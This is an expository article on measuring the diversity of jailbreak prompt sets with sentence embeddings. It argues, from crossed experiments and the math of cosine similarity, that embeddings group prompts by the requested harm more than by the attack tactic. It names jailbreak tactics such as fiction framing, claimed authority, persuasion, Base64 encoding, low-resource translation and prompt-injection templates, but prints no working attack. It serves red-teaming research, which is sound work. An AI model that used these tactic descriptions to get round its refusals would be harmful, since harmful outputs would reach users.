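# Why sentence embeddings group jailbreak prompts by harm rather than by tactic

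## Harms, tactics and how sentence embeddings score diversity

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone hostile does. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind a chatbot, this mostly involves writing jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get answers that the model's developers trained it to refuse. People write some of these prompts by hand, but many research groups have another language model write hundreds or thousands at a time. That is too many to compare by eye, so it is hard to tell whether a batch contains many different attacks or one attack reworded.

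Testers therefore score a set's diversity with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector. They encode every prompt and average the distances between the vectors, taking a large average as a sign of a varied set. But these vectors seem to depend much more on what is requested than on the tactic used to request it. If so, a set that uses one tactic on many subjects can score as more varied than a set that uses many tactics on one subject.

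Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rainbow Teaming* that attacks should be varied because a narrow test misses weaknesses and because a model needs diverse attacks in safety training to learn to resist a wide range of them. Tava (2026) writes in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* that an attacker that keeps making similar attacks gives the defender fewer kinds of failure to learn from. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, are more concerned with evaluation, where a repetitive attacker leaves the tester checking near-duplicates.

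Test prompts have to vary in both harm and tactic, because variety in one doesn't make up for a lack of variety in the other. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tests models on several categories of hazard and with several attack tactics. In its first jailbreak benchmark, the tactics differed widely in how well they worked, so a tester who had tried only one would have got a result that depended heavily on which tactic it was.

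### The grid

The *harm* is the specific harmful thing a prompt asks for, such as a phishing email that impersonates a bank. A *harm category* is a broad class of harms, such as fraud. The *tactic* is the technique used to get the model to comply, such as role play. Papers also call the harm the goal, the intent or the behavior, and they call the tactic the strategy, the style or the framing. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what an attack elicits from how it elicits it, and notes that one harm category can go with many tactics and vice versa.

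The smallest useful example has two harms and two tactics:

| | Fiction | Claimed authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Phishing email** | A: a request for a phishing email, presented as part of a story | B: a request for a phishing email, from someone who claims to train office staff in security |
| **Car theft** | C: a request for a way to steal a car, presented as part of a story | D: a request for a way to steal a car, from someone who claims to teach at a police academy |

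A and B share a harm, as do C and D. A and C share a tactic, as do B and D. The diagonal pairs, A with D and B with C, share neither. A test set that applies every tactic to every harm, as this one does, has a *crossed design*.

Grids like this one are common in red-teaming, though most list harm categories where this one lists single harms. Samvelyan and colleagues used ten risk categories and ten attack styles. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reused the scheme with ten risks and twelve styles. Wang and colleagues use fourteen categories, one of which, non-violent crimes, includes money laundering, arson and hacking. Two prompts from that category can ask for almost unrelated things, so sharing a category is a much weaker condition than sharing a harm. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues criticize some existing taxonomies for emphasizing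 risk categories over jailbreaking techniques. MLCommons (2026) argues for sorting attacks by mechanism first, because the taxonomy determines what a benchmark covers and how evenly it samples.

Changing the harm in a prompt while keeping the tactic fixed also changes text that doesn't name the harm. In the right-hand column of the grid, the tactic is nominally the same in both rows, but the security trainer had to become a police instructor because a security trainer has no obvious reason to ask about stealing cars. The same problem appears at scale in *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to rewrite prompts with the same framing but a different goal. In one example, a friend turns to a trusted adviser, and when the goal changes, the friend's troubles change from a child's university place to a struggling small business.

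Some tactics hardly transfer between harms. Song and colleagues label attacks with a published dictionary of 397 fine-grained strategies, and one entry consists of asking for suppliers or marketplaces for illicit goods. That works for a request about drugs or weapons but not for a request to defame someone, which involves nothing to buy. It is also doubtful that this is a tactic. The entry's definition separates asking where to obtain a thing from asking how to produce it, and by the definitions above those are two different harms. An attacker that moves from one to the other gets credit for a new strategy when it has changed what it is requesting.

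Farzam and colleagues conclude that goals and framings are "not freely composable" because many combinations produce incoherent or implausible prompts. They add that any representation that splits a prompt into goal and framing must therefore leave the two somewhat correlated. A tester who wants a crossed design, which pairs every tactic with every harm, can either drop the tactics that suit only some harms or accept some strained prompts where the tactic doesn't fit the harm.

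### From a text to a score

A sentence encoder turns a text of any length into a vector, called the text's *embedding*, with a fixed number of coordinates. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, one of the encoders that Song and colleagues use, outputs 3,072 coordinates. A single coordinate usually has no meaning that a person could name. The useful information is in how close the embeddings of different texts are to each other. Encoders commonly learn this arrangement through contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of chosen pairs of texts together and pushes those of other pairs apart.

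The standard measure of nearness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect it.

For a set $S$ of $n$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with embeddings $e(x_i)$, the *pairwise diversity score* is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

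$$D(S) = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(e(x_i), e(x_j)\big)$$

The factor in front of the sum is there because $n$ prompts form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

Take prompts A, B and D from the grid, and suppose that an encoder with only two coordinates places them at $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$. (These positions are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) All three vectors have length 1, so each cosine is just the dot product:

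- A and B, same harm: $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.6 = 0.8$
- B and D, same tactic: $0.8 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$
- A and D, nothing shared: $1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0$

The average is $1.4/3 \approx 0.47$, so the score is about 0.53.

The pair A and B scores $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and the pair B and D scores $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The second pair scores twice as high as the first, even though it uses one tactic and the first uses two. If real encoders behave like this invented one, a tester can easily raise the score by adding harms.

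Papers report the same quantity in several forms. Song and colleagues halve it so that it runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the 0.53 above would be 0.27. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) gives the mean cosine similarity, so a lower value means more diversity. The choice of form doesn't change which of two sets is scored as more diverse.

A more serious problem is that researchers interpret nearly the same score in different ways. *RedTopic* (2025) averages negative cosine similarities between embeddings, which is the pairwise diversity score minus a constant, and calls the result *topic* diversity, meaning how distinct the malicious subject of a prompt is from the others. Other work uses nearly the same formula to measure how varied the attacks are. Both interpretations can't be right in general unless subject and technique vary together. Wang and colleagues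 think that optimizing for distance between embeddings need not produce variety in either attack style or risk category.

### One harm or many

A score also depends on which prompts the tester pairs up. Tava uses a *within-harm* score, which compares only prompts that ask for the same thing. The attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 harms. Tava averages the cosine distance over the pairs within each harm (28 pairs if all eight attacks are valid), then compares the total with the same attacker's total before training. At the end of three training runs, the attackers kept between 61 and 63 percent of their original spread. A narrower range of harms can't explain the drop, because both prompts in each pair asked for the same harm. The drop could still reflect something other than tactics, since wording and length also affect embeddings. Tava separately compared attacks of similar length.

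An *across-harm* score pools prompts for many harms and compares everything with everything. Song and colleagues work out what this does to the mix of pairs. Ten prompts for each of ten harms make 100 prompts and 4,950 pairs, of which only 450 share a harm. In general, with $H$ harms and $m$ prompts for each, the share of same-harm pairs is

$$w = \frac{m-1}{Hm-1}$$

which is 1/11 in their example. The pooled score is then a weighted average,

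$$D_{\text{across}} = w\,D_{\text{same harm}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{different harms}}$$

and the weight on the first term shrinks quickly as the benchmark grows. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 harms. Pool ten prompts for each and about one pair in 580 shares a harm.

Suppose an attacker starts writing the same prompt ten times for each harm. Its within-harm score drops to zero. Its across-harm score loses only the first term, which was already close to zero, and the second term can stay high because the prompts still cover 520 different harms. Song and colleagues likewise say that differences in topic inflate the across-harm score for every method.

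This does not by itself make the across-harm score useless. Pairs with different harms can also share a tactic or differ in one, so if embeddings responded strongly to tactics, the second term would also penalize an attacker that uses a single tactic. Whether they do depends on the encoder and can't be determined by counting pairs.

### The claim

Three averages are enough to state the claim, and Song and colleagues tabulate them for real prompts. Let $s_{HT}$ be the mean cosine similarity of pairs that share both harm and tactic, which are different wordings from the same cell of the grid. Let $s_H$ be the mean for pairs that share only the harm, and $s_T$ the mean for pairs that share only the tactic.

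The first part of the claim is that prompts for the same harm with different tactics are closer than prompts with the same tactic for different harms:

$$s_H > s_T$$

On the grid, A–B and C–D are on average more similar than A–C and B–D. The second part is that changing the harm moves the embedding more than changing the tactic does:

$$s_{HT} - s_T > s_{HT} - s_H$$

The left side is the similarity lost when the harm changes and the tactic stays, and the right side is the similarity lost when the tactic changes and the harm stays. (For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two embeddings is $2(1-\cos)$, so losing similarity and moving further away are the same thing.)

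Cancelling $s_{HT}$ from the second inequality and rearranging gives the first, so no experiment can confirm one and refute the other as long as both losses start from the same baseline. The second form is still useful because it shows how much similarity falls when the harm or the tactic changes. Suppose $s_{HT}$ is 0.70 and $s_H$ is 0.60, so changing the tactic lowers similarity by 0.10. The claim holds whether $s_T$ is 0.58 or 0.30. If $s_T$ is 0.58, changing the harm lowers similarity by 0.12, so harm and tactic matter about equally and the diversity score is a fair mixture of both. If $s_T$ is 0.30, changing the harm lowers similarity by 0.40, four times as much as changing the tactic, and the score mostly reflects differences in harm.

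The baseline also accounts for differences in wording. Two wordings of one prompt never score exactly 1, so A and B would be some distance apart even if they used the same tactic. If $s_{HT}$ exceeds $s_H$ by more than sampling noise, the tactic does affect the embedding. This is consistent with the claim, which is only that the tactic affects the embedding less than the harm does.

The clearest evidence against this claim would be a crossed design in which $s_T$ equaled or exceeded $s_H$ across several encoders and a reasonable range of harms. The range matters because $s_T$ and $s_H$ are averages that depend on the choice of test set. Similar harms, such as two kinds of phishing email, raise $s_T$, and similar tactics raise $s_H$. Similar tactics are a real risk with fine-grained lists. Song and colleagues use seven broad strategies for one purpose and the dictionary of 397 for another,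 and two of the 397 may differ very little. A result from one pairing of harms and tactics is therefore weak evidence about encoders in general, whether or not it supports the claim.

Some edge cases reverse this pattern. *PHANTOM* (2026) is a dataset of nearly 30,000 attacks on models that accept both images and text. In some attacks, the text is a shared template and the harm is in the image. Comparing only the text would give similarities near 100 percent whatever the harm, so the dataset's similarity check leaves out one such attack type. In these cases $s_T$ is close to 1 and the inequality fails, but only because the encoder never receives the image containing the harm.

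A text-only version of this would count more strongly against the claim that sentence embeddings group jailbreak prompts by harm. Song and colleagues describe attackers that reuse a fixed persona and output format for every harm and change only the request. If the fixed part is long and the request is one short clause, an encoder could give two such prompts nearly identical embeddings even though they ask for different things, while two prompts for the same harm under different templates could lie far apart. For attack sets made of such prompts, the claim would be false, and the pairwise diversity score would fall when an attacker repeats itself, as its users want.

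## Experiments that vary the harm and the tactic separately

Song and colleagues built a crossed set of prompts to measure the three averages. They paired 50 requests from AdvBench with two samples of tactics, giving 250 combinations with the first sample and 450 with the second. The first sample has five tactics from the dictionary of 397 tactics that Dabas and colleagues published in 2026 as *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. The second has nine from PAP, a list of 40 persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. A single language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote each prompt from the request, the tactic and an instruction to merge the two.

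Two sentence encoders, text-embedding-3-large and the open-weight Qwen3-Embedding-8B, then embedded the prompts. The last column of the table shows the loss from changing the harm divided by the loss from changing the tactic.

| Tactics | Encoder | Both shared ($s_{HT}$) | Only harm shared ($s_H$) | Only tactic shared ($s_T$) | Loss when tactic changes | Loss when harm changes | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
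| Déjà Vu (5) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 | 0.068 | 0.370 | 5.4 |
| Déjà Vu (5) | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 | 0.089 | 0.283 | 3.2 |
| PAP (9) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 | 0.098 | 0.313 | 3.2 |
| PAP (9) | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 | 0.129 | 0.294 | 2.3 |

In every row, $s_H$ exceeds $s_T$ by 0.165 to 0.302. Changing the harm lowers similarity 2.3 to 5.4 times as much as changing the tactic does, so both parts of the claim hold for these prompts.

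Grouping by harm has a large effect on the pairwise diversity score. Based on the first row, a set that uses one tactic on 50 harms scores $1 - 0.347 = 0.653$ on average, while a set that uses five tactics on one harm, with one prompt per tactic, scores $1 - 0.649 = 0.351$. Even in the last row, where the tactic matters most, the single-tactic set scores higher than the single-harm set, at 0.612 compared with 0.447.

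The tactic has some effect, since $s_{HT}$ exceeds $s_H$ in every row. The four rows represent only two independent experiments, because both encoders embedded the same two sets of prompts. The ratio also depends on the encoder. On the Déjà Vu prompts, it is 5.4 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 3.2 with text-embedding-3-large. On both sets of prompts, similarity falls more with Qwen than with text-embedding-3-large when the harm changes, and less when the tactic changes.

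### The pairs that share nothing

A crossed design also contains pairs that share neither harm nor tactic. Song and colleagues don't report the average for these pairs, $s_N$, in the table or in the appendix on the experiment, which makes the 0.347 for a shared tactic hard to interpret. Even unrelated pairs have something in common, because every prompt asks for something harmful and the same model wrote them all. If these pairs also average about 0.347, sharing a tactic adds nothing when the harms differ, but if they average 0.15, it adds a lot.

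One way to estimate the missing number is to assume that the two effects add up, so that sharing a tactic raises similarity by the same amount whether or not the prompts also share a harm. For the first row, this gives

$$s_N \approx s_H + s_T - s_{HT} = 0.649 + 0.347 - 0.717 = 0.279$$

and for the other rows 0.312, 0.294 and 0.259.

The assumption may be wrong, but it can only be wrong in one direction. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let $m_{ht}$ be the average embedding of prompts that apply tactic $t$ to harm $h$. For two harms $h, h'$ and two tactics $t, t'$, take

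$$d = (m_{ht} - m_{ht'}) - (m_{h't} - m_{h't'})$$

The first bracket is the shift in the embedding when the tactic changes for harm $h$, and the second is the same shift for harm $h'$. If a change of tactic shifts the embedding identically for every harm, $d$ is zero. In general, averaging over all choices of harms and tactics gives

$$\text{average of } \|d\|^2 = 4\,(s_{HT} - s_H - s_T + s_N)$$

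A squared length can't be negative, so $s_N \geq s_H + s_T - s_{HT}$. The additive estimate is therefore the lowest value that $s_N$ can take, apart from sampling error. (This requires that every combination count equally and that the two prompts in a both-shared pair be separate attempts at the same instruction.)

$s_N$ also has an upper bound. If the shift from one tactic to another is averaged over many harms, the squared length of the result, averaged over pairs of tactics, is $2(s_T - s_N)$. This can't be negative either, so $s_N$ is at most $s_T$. With only 50 harms, $s_N$ could exceed $s_T$, but by less than 0.003.

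In the first row, the missing average therefore lies between 0.279 and about 0.347, which rules out 0.15. Sharing a tactic adds at most 0.068 to the similarity of two prompts with different harms, while sharing a harm adds between 0.302 and 0.370 to the similarity of two prompts with different tactics. In the last row, sharing a tactic adds at most 0.129 and sharing a harm adds between 0.165 and 0.294. The additive estimate is the assumption most favorable to the tactic, because any higher $s_N$ shrinks the tactic's contribution proportionally more than the harm's. The ratios in the table are therefore minimums when the comparison starts from unrelated pairs.

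By these bounds, an attacker who uses only one tactic loses little on the across-harm score. Fifty prompts that each target a different harm with the same tactic score 0.653, as the first row shows. If the same 50 harms are spread evenly over five tactics, 225 of the 1,225 pairs still share a tactic and 1,000 share neither harm nor tactic, so the score lies between 0.653 and 0.709. Using five tactics instead of one therefore raises the score by at most 0.056, and possibly not at all.

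### One writer, few tactics, specific harms

DeepSeek-V4-Pro presumably has habits of phrasing that appear in everything it writes, but these raise all three averages by similar amounts and mostly cancel out in the differences between them. A bigger worry is that it may have applied the tactics weakly. A prompt that states the request outright and adds one sentence of persuasion gives an encoder much less of the tactic to respond to than one that hides the request in a long scene. Song and colleagues report neither the lengths of the prompts nor any check that each prompt used its assigned tactic, so weak use of the tactics could partly explain the small tactic effect.

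The writer may also have adapted each tactic to the harm, just as the security trainer in the grid of two harms and two tactics had to become a police instructor. Two prompts with nominally the same tactic would then share less text, which would lower $s_T$. Part of the loss from "changing the harm" would therefore come from changes in the surrounding story. This may not be a flaw, since real attackers also adapt their tactics to the harm.

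The experiment also lacks a measure of spread and a stated number of prompts per combination (it must be at least two, or no pairs would share both harm and tactic). This matters most for the ratios, since the first row's ratio divides by only 0.068. If $s_{HT}$ were 0.737 instead of 0.717, that ratio would drop from 5.4 to 4.4, and if it were 0.697, the ratio would rise to 7.3. The gap between $s_H$ and $s_T$ is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on $s_{HT}$.

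Five tactics out of 397 is a small sample, and Song and colleagues don't name the five or explain how they chose them. Some entries in the dictionary would make a poor test. One is to ask openly for guidance on something illegal, which adds almost nothing to the plain request. Another, about suppliers of illicit goods, changes the harm itself, which would lower $s_H$ and make the claim look weaker than it is.

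PAP has a different limitation. Its techniques all work by persuasion, so the request stays in readable prose, where an encoder can easily detect it. Other tactics hide the request. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare attack prompts with the plain requests behind them. Their own attacks, which reframe a request in fluent prose, had an average similarity to the plain request of 0.62 to 0.64. The average was 0.14 to 0.20 for attacks that translate the request into Zulu, and 0.10 to 0.12 for attacks that encode it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

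So a change of tactic can remove nearly all the similarity between two prompts for the same harm. Two Base64 prompts for different harms might well be closer to each other than either is to its own plain version, which would reverse the inequality. This is a guess, because Hossain and colleagues don't report that comparison and their encoder differs from the two in the crossed experiment. A multilingual encoder would probably do better on the Zulu. Still, the result in the table is most reliable for tactics that leave the request readable.

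The 50 harms are specific requests, so the table is limited evidence about grids with harm categories on one axis, such as the one Samvelyan and colleagues used. Two prompts from one category could be as different as two unrelated requests, as similar as two versions of one request, or anywhere in between. Song and colleagues could measure this by splitting their different-harm pairs into same-category and different-category pairs, but they report a single average. The ratio of 2.3 to 5.4 therefore applies to changing the request, and the ratio for changing the category could be smaller.

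Song and colleagues left all-MiniLM-L6-v2 out of the crossed experiment, although they use this small, popular encoder for the diversity scores in the rest of their paper. Those scores hint that MiniLM responds to harm. For each of the ten attackers they compare, on both benchmarks, MiniLM places attacks on the same harm closer together than attacks pooled across harms. If an attacker uses roughly the same tactics for every harm, this difference should appear only if the encoder responds to the harm. But if an attacker chooses tactics to suit the harm, the tactics would also widen the difference, so this is far from a controlled test.

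### Plain requests grouped by type of attack

Hossain and colleagues also give more direct evidence about MiniLM, from requests about computer crime that use no tactic. They sorted the requests into 14 categories, such as phishing and keylogging (secretly recording what someone types), by majority vote of six language models. They then embedded the requests with MiniLM and grouped them into 14 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into a chosen number of compact groups. They conclude that the clusters have "meaningful structure" and support their taxonomy. They cite keylogging, password cracking and privilege escalation, each of which falls almost entirely into one cluster.

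Two of those three examples are probably uninformative. The counts in the results are multiples of about 912, the number of strategy sets that Hossain and colleagues combined with each request, so the clustering data seem to contain each plain request 912 times. Password cracking and privilege escalation each have exactly 912 entries, which suggests that each consists of a single repeated request. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so they had to land in the same cluster.

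Dividing the other counts by 912 gives a fairer picture:

- All five keylogging requests share a cluster.
- Five of the six phishing requests share a cluster, and so do eight of the eleven on social engineering.
- The three requests on data exfiltration are in three different clusters.
- Malware has about 71 requests, spread over 13 of the 14 clusters, and the largest group holds about 27 of them.

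The phishing cluster also contains about seven malware requests. MiniLM's embeddings evidently reflect something related to the harm category, but the clusters match the categories only loosely, especially the broad ones.

Some of the looseness may come from the labels. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between labelers from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), is only 0.053 for the six models overall. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the number of categories and a conservative way of calculating kappa. Agreement within single categories is much higher, from 0.37 for malware to 0.80 for backdoors. The keylogging label looks reliable, since two human annotators agreed with it every time in an audit.

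Even with perfect labels, this would be weaker evidence than the crossed experiment. Plain requests have no tactic, so harm is nearly the only thing left to group them by. The result shows that MiniLM can tell some harms apart, but not that harm affects its embeddings more than tactic does, because an encoder that responded ten times as strongly to tactics could produce the same clusters.

Hossain and colleagues already have the data for a much better test. Their full dataset is a crossed design far larger than that of Song and colleagues: 125 requests, each combined with 912 strategy sets, for 114,000 prompts. Clustering those prompts and checking whether the clusters follow the request or the strategy would address the question directly. (Each strategy set mixes several tactics, so different sets can overlap, which would need some care.)

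### Tests that take the request out

The opposite experiment removes the request and keeps the tactic. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, did this for prompt injections, which are texts that get a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those from the application's developer or user. An attacker may plant one in an email or web page that the model will read. Damianakis and Psounis collected 4,663 injection templates from public benchmarks, removed the words that state the request, and labeled each template with the techniques it uses. They then embedded the templates and grouped them into 33 clusters with k-means to see how well the clusters matched the technique labels.

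They measured the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the same encoder that gave the highest ratio in the crossed experiment, scored 0.261. A larger encoder, F2LLM-v2-14B, scored 0.363. Simply grouping the templates by the benchmark they came from scored 0.40. (None of these could reach 1, because the templates carry 631 different combinations of techniques and there are only 33 clusters.)

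This suggests that the harmful request doesn't fully explain why the tactic has such a small effect. Even with the request removed, general-purpose encoders group the templates by technique less well than sorting them by source does. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the encoders' sensitivity to topic, vocabulary and grammar, which differ between benchmarks even where the technique is the same. However, prompt injections differ from jailbreaks in what they attack, and the labels describe how a text overrides trusted instructions, so the scores are only a rough guide to how encoders group jailbreaks.

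In one of their results, the embeddings group texts by tactic rather than by subject, the reverse of what the crossed experiment found. The benchmark ASB contributes 2,000 templates built from 400 tool names, with five wrappers (the text around the name) for each. These templates fall into three clusters, which all contain the same 400 names and differ only in the techniques of the wrappers.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, for two reasons. First, the clusters come from F2LLM-v2-14B with an added instruction to represent how a prompt is constructed, so they don't show what a general-purpose encoder does by default. Second, the subject is only a tool name inside a wrapper that repeats 400 times, which is close to the template case, where long shared text outweighs a short request. Repeated wording could explain the grouping even if the encoder isn't sensitive to technique itself.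 When two templates from different benchmarks use identical sets of techniques, even the instructed encoder puts them in the same cluster only 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for random pairs.

Internal activations, the numbers a language model computes while it processes a prompt, offer a comparison with sentence embeddings. Plots of these activations in *TERM* (2026) show some families of jailbreaks forming fairly distinct clusters and others overlapping. The paper treats the plots as qualitative only, and they don't separate the harm from the tactic.

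*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) comes closer to a crossed test. The researchers recorded a model's activations for harmful requests with and without a jailbreak and subtracted one from the other, which removes much of what the two versions share, including the harm. The differences clustered clearly by type of jailbreak. This held even for GCG, which appends a different meaningless string to each request, so repeated wording can't explain that cluster. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) applies the same kind of subtraction to embeddings of the plain request and the full prompt, and the differences again group by method.

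Neither result conflicts with the crossed experiment, since the subtraction removes the harm before anything is grouped, but both are relevant to its missing average. If the difference between a prompt and its plain request depends mainly on the method, then a tactic shifts the embedding in much the same way for every harm. In this additive case, $s_N$ in the first row would be nearer to 0.279 than to 0.347. The evidence for this is two-dimensional plots of other attack methods, so the direct measurement would still be worth making. It needs no new prompts.

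## Why sentence encoders weight the harm more than the tactic

The crossed experiment shows how strongly embeddings respond to harm and to tactic, but it doesn't explain why they respond more to harm. Song and colleagues didn't vary the encoders' training, the number of words two prompts share, or how much of a prompt the request takes up, and any of these could be the cause.

The three explanations predict different results. If training is responsible, encoders trained on other kinds of text pairs should respond more to tactics. If shared vocabulary is responsible, word counts should also group prompts by harm, even without training. If the share of the text taken up by the harm or the tactic matters most, putting a short request inside a long enough template should make prompts group by tactic instead. More than one explanation could be true. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary text,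 so applying it to jailbreak prompts takes some inference.

### Training on pairs of texts

Developers usually build a sentence encoder by taking a language model and giving it contrastive training on pairs of texts that belong together. Common sources are paraphrases, questions with their answers, and inference pairs, in which one sentence follows from the other. The usual objective is the InfoNCE loss. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, trains a small encoder with a loss of this form. For an anchor text $a$, a positive $p$ that should end up close to it, and negatives $n_1, \dots, n_K$ that should end up further away, the loss is

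$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(a,p)/\tau)}{\exp(s(a,p)/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s(a,n_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, and the negatives are mostly other texts in the same training batch. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, so the loss is near zero when the positive is much closer to the anchor than any negative. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity changes the share. At Adeola's value of 0.05, a text that is 0.1 more similar to the anchor than another has a share $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as large.

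Take an anchor in which someone who is writing a novel about a baker asks how she would keep a sourdough starter alive in winter. The positive is a plain question about keeping a starter alive in cold weather. The only negative comes from someone who is writing a novel about a sailor and asks how he would splice a rope. With invented similarities, three encoders would have these losses:

- One that responds mainly to the novel-writing gives the positive 0.50 and the negative 0.70, for a loss of 4.02.
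- One that responds to both the novel-writing and the subject gives 0.70 and 0.60, for a loss of 0.13.
- One that responds almost entirely to the subject gives 0.80 and 0.30, for a loss of 0.00005.

Even the middle encoder can lower its loss by ignoring the novel. The slope of the loss with respect to $s(a,n)$ is the negative's share divided by $\tau$, or $0.12/0.05 \approx 2.4$, so training keeps pushing the two novelists' questions apart.

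The result depends on the positive, though. A faithful paraphrase of the anchor would have mentioned the novel too, so it would not have trained the encoder to ignore the novel. Role play and claimed authority are part of a prompt's content, so a careful paraphrase keeps them. Paraphrase data therefore train an encoder to ignore wording, but do much less to make it ignore tactics. Question-answer pairs are more likely to train an encoder to ignore tactics, because an answer about sourdough doesn't mention the asker's novel. Inference pairs often drop details as well. In an example from Adeola, a sentence about a person in an orange shirt reaching up implies a shorter one that leaves out the shirt.

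Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) give a theoretical version of this in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They assume that each item has one part that stays the same across a training pair and another that may change. They prove that, under certain conditions, training recovers the constant part, possibly in a rearranged form. They call the constant part content and the rest style, so "style" in their theorem means whatever may differ within a pair. Their experiments use images, and text may not meet the theorem's conditions.

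The best evidence that the choice of pairs matters for text is an experiment on writing style. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 210,000 triplets of Reddit comments. Each triplet had an anchor, a comment by the same author and a comment by someone else. The three versions of the training data differed only in the third comment, which came from a random place, the same forum as the anchor or the same conversation. In the conversation version, topic does little to tell the authors apart.

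Each model then had to match an anchor sentence to either a paraphrase in a different style or a sentence about something else in the same style. Random guessing would pick the style match half the time. RoBERTa picked it 5 percent of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did so 24 percent of the time with random negatives, 32 percent with negatives from the same forum and 42 percent with negatives from the same conversation. Only the negatives differed between the fine-tuned versions, so the rise from 24 to 42 percent is strong evidence that training pairs affect how much weight embeddings give to style relative to content.

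The 5 percent result suggests that contrastive training isn't the whole explanation, because plain RoBERTa has had none and its embeddings already favored content heavily. They also contained plenty of information about style. In a version of the test where content couldn't help distinguish the options, plain RoBERTa got 80 percent right, and the fine-tuned models got 71 to 73 percent.

*StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) controlled the pairs more tightly. GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as active voice. In the training triplets, the positive shares the anchor's style but not its subject, and half of the negatives are the anchor rewritten without the feature. Their best encoder on the style-or-content test picked the style match 31 percent of the time, against 22 percent for the model of Wegmann and colleagues. (The 42 percent given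 earlier for that model is an average over 1,830 tasks, 1,630 of which concern formality or complexity, whereas Patel and colleagues weight five features equally.) So even encoders trained for style usually chose the content match.

In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tested ordinary sentence encoders, style encoders and language models on 96 datasets, with tasks such as telling whether two texts have the same author. The table's last column gives accuracy at matching texts by style when a wrong option has the same topic.

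| Model | Kind of model | Overall style score | Accuracy with a same-topic wrong option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleDistance | Encoder trained on style pairs | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Language model that fills in hidden words | 48.7 | 24.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | Language model that fills in hidden words | 47.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Language model that predicts the next word | 36.6 | 24.9 |
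| E5-large-v2 | Encoder trained on meaning | 41.8 | 15.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Encoder trained on meaning | 40.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Encoder trained on meaning | 34.7 | 23.1 |
| TF-IDF n-grams | Counts of short sequences, with rare ones weighted up | 41.5 | 13.7 |
| Function words | Counts of words such as "the" and "you" | 36.5 | 14.5 |

Every model that fills in hidden words had a higher overall score than every encoder trained on meaning, as one would expect if training on meaning removes information about style. The comparison is less clear for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the two encoders in the crossed experiment, because Qwen3.5-4B-Base scored only 1.9 points higher despite having no sentence-embedding training. The low score of Qwen3-Embedding-8B may therefore be due more to the kind of language model it is built on than to contrastive training. In the last column, every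 model except StyleDistance scores 25 percent or lower, whether or not it was trained on meaning.

An older experiment on safety prompts allows a rough check. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, studied how well eleven sentence encoders separate harmful prompts from similar harmless ones. One group of 25 pairs sets a harmful act beside the same act in a harmless context, such as stealing a car and stealing a car in a video game. This resembles a very short fiction tactic, although here the context really does make the request harmless. The average similarity was 0.592 on a scale where 0 is the average for random prompts and 1 is identical. That was the second highest of ten groups, and Kim and colleagues conclude that encoders respond to the core of a prompt and miss its context. (The rescaling matters, because the raw average for random prompts ranged from 0.09 to 0.72 depending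 on the encoder.)

Two of the eleven encoders are versions of SimCSE. The supervised version was trained on inference pairs. The unsupervised version was trained to match each sentence with itself, passed through the network twice with different random parts switched off, which doesn't train the encoder to discard context. If inference pairs were the main cause, the unsupervised version should separate the car thefts better, but the difference was small, with a similarity of 0.625 compared with 0.634 for the supervised version. The gap was larger for another encoder, LLM2vec, at 0.429 unsupervised and 0.546 supervised, but those two versions were built on different language models.

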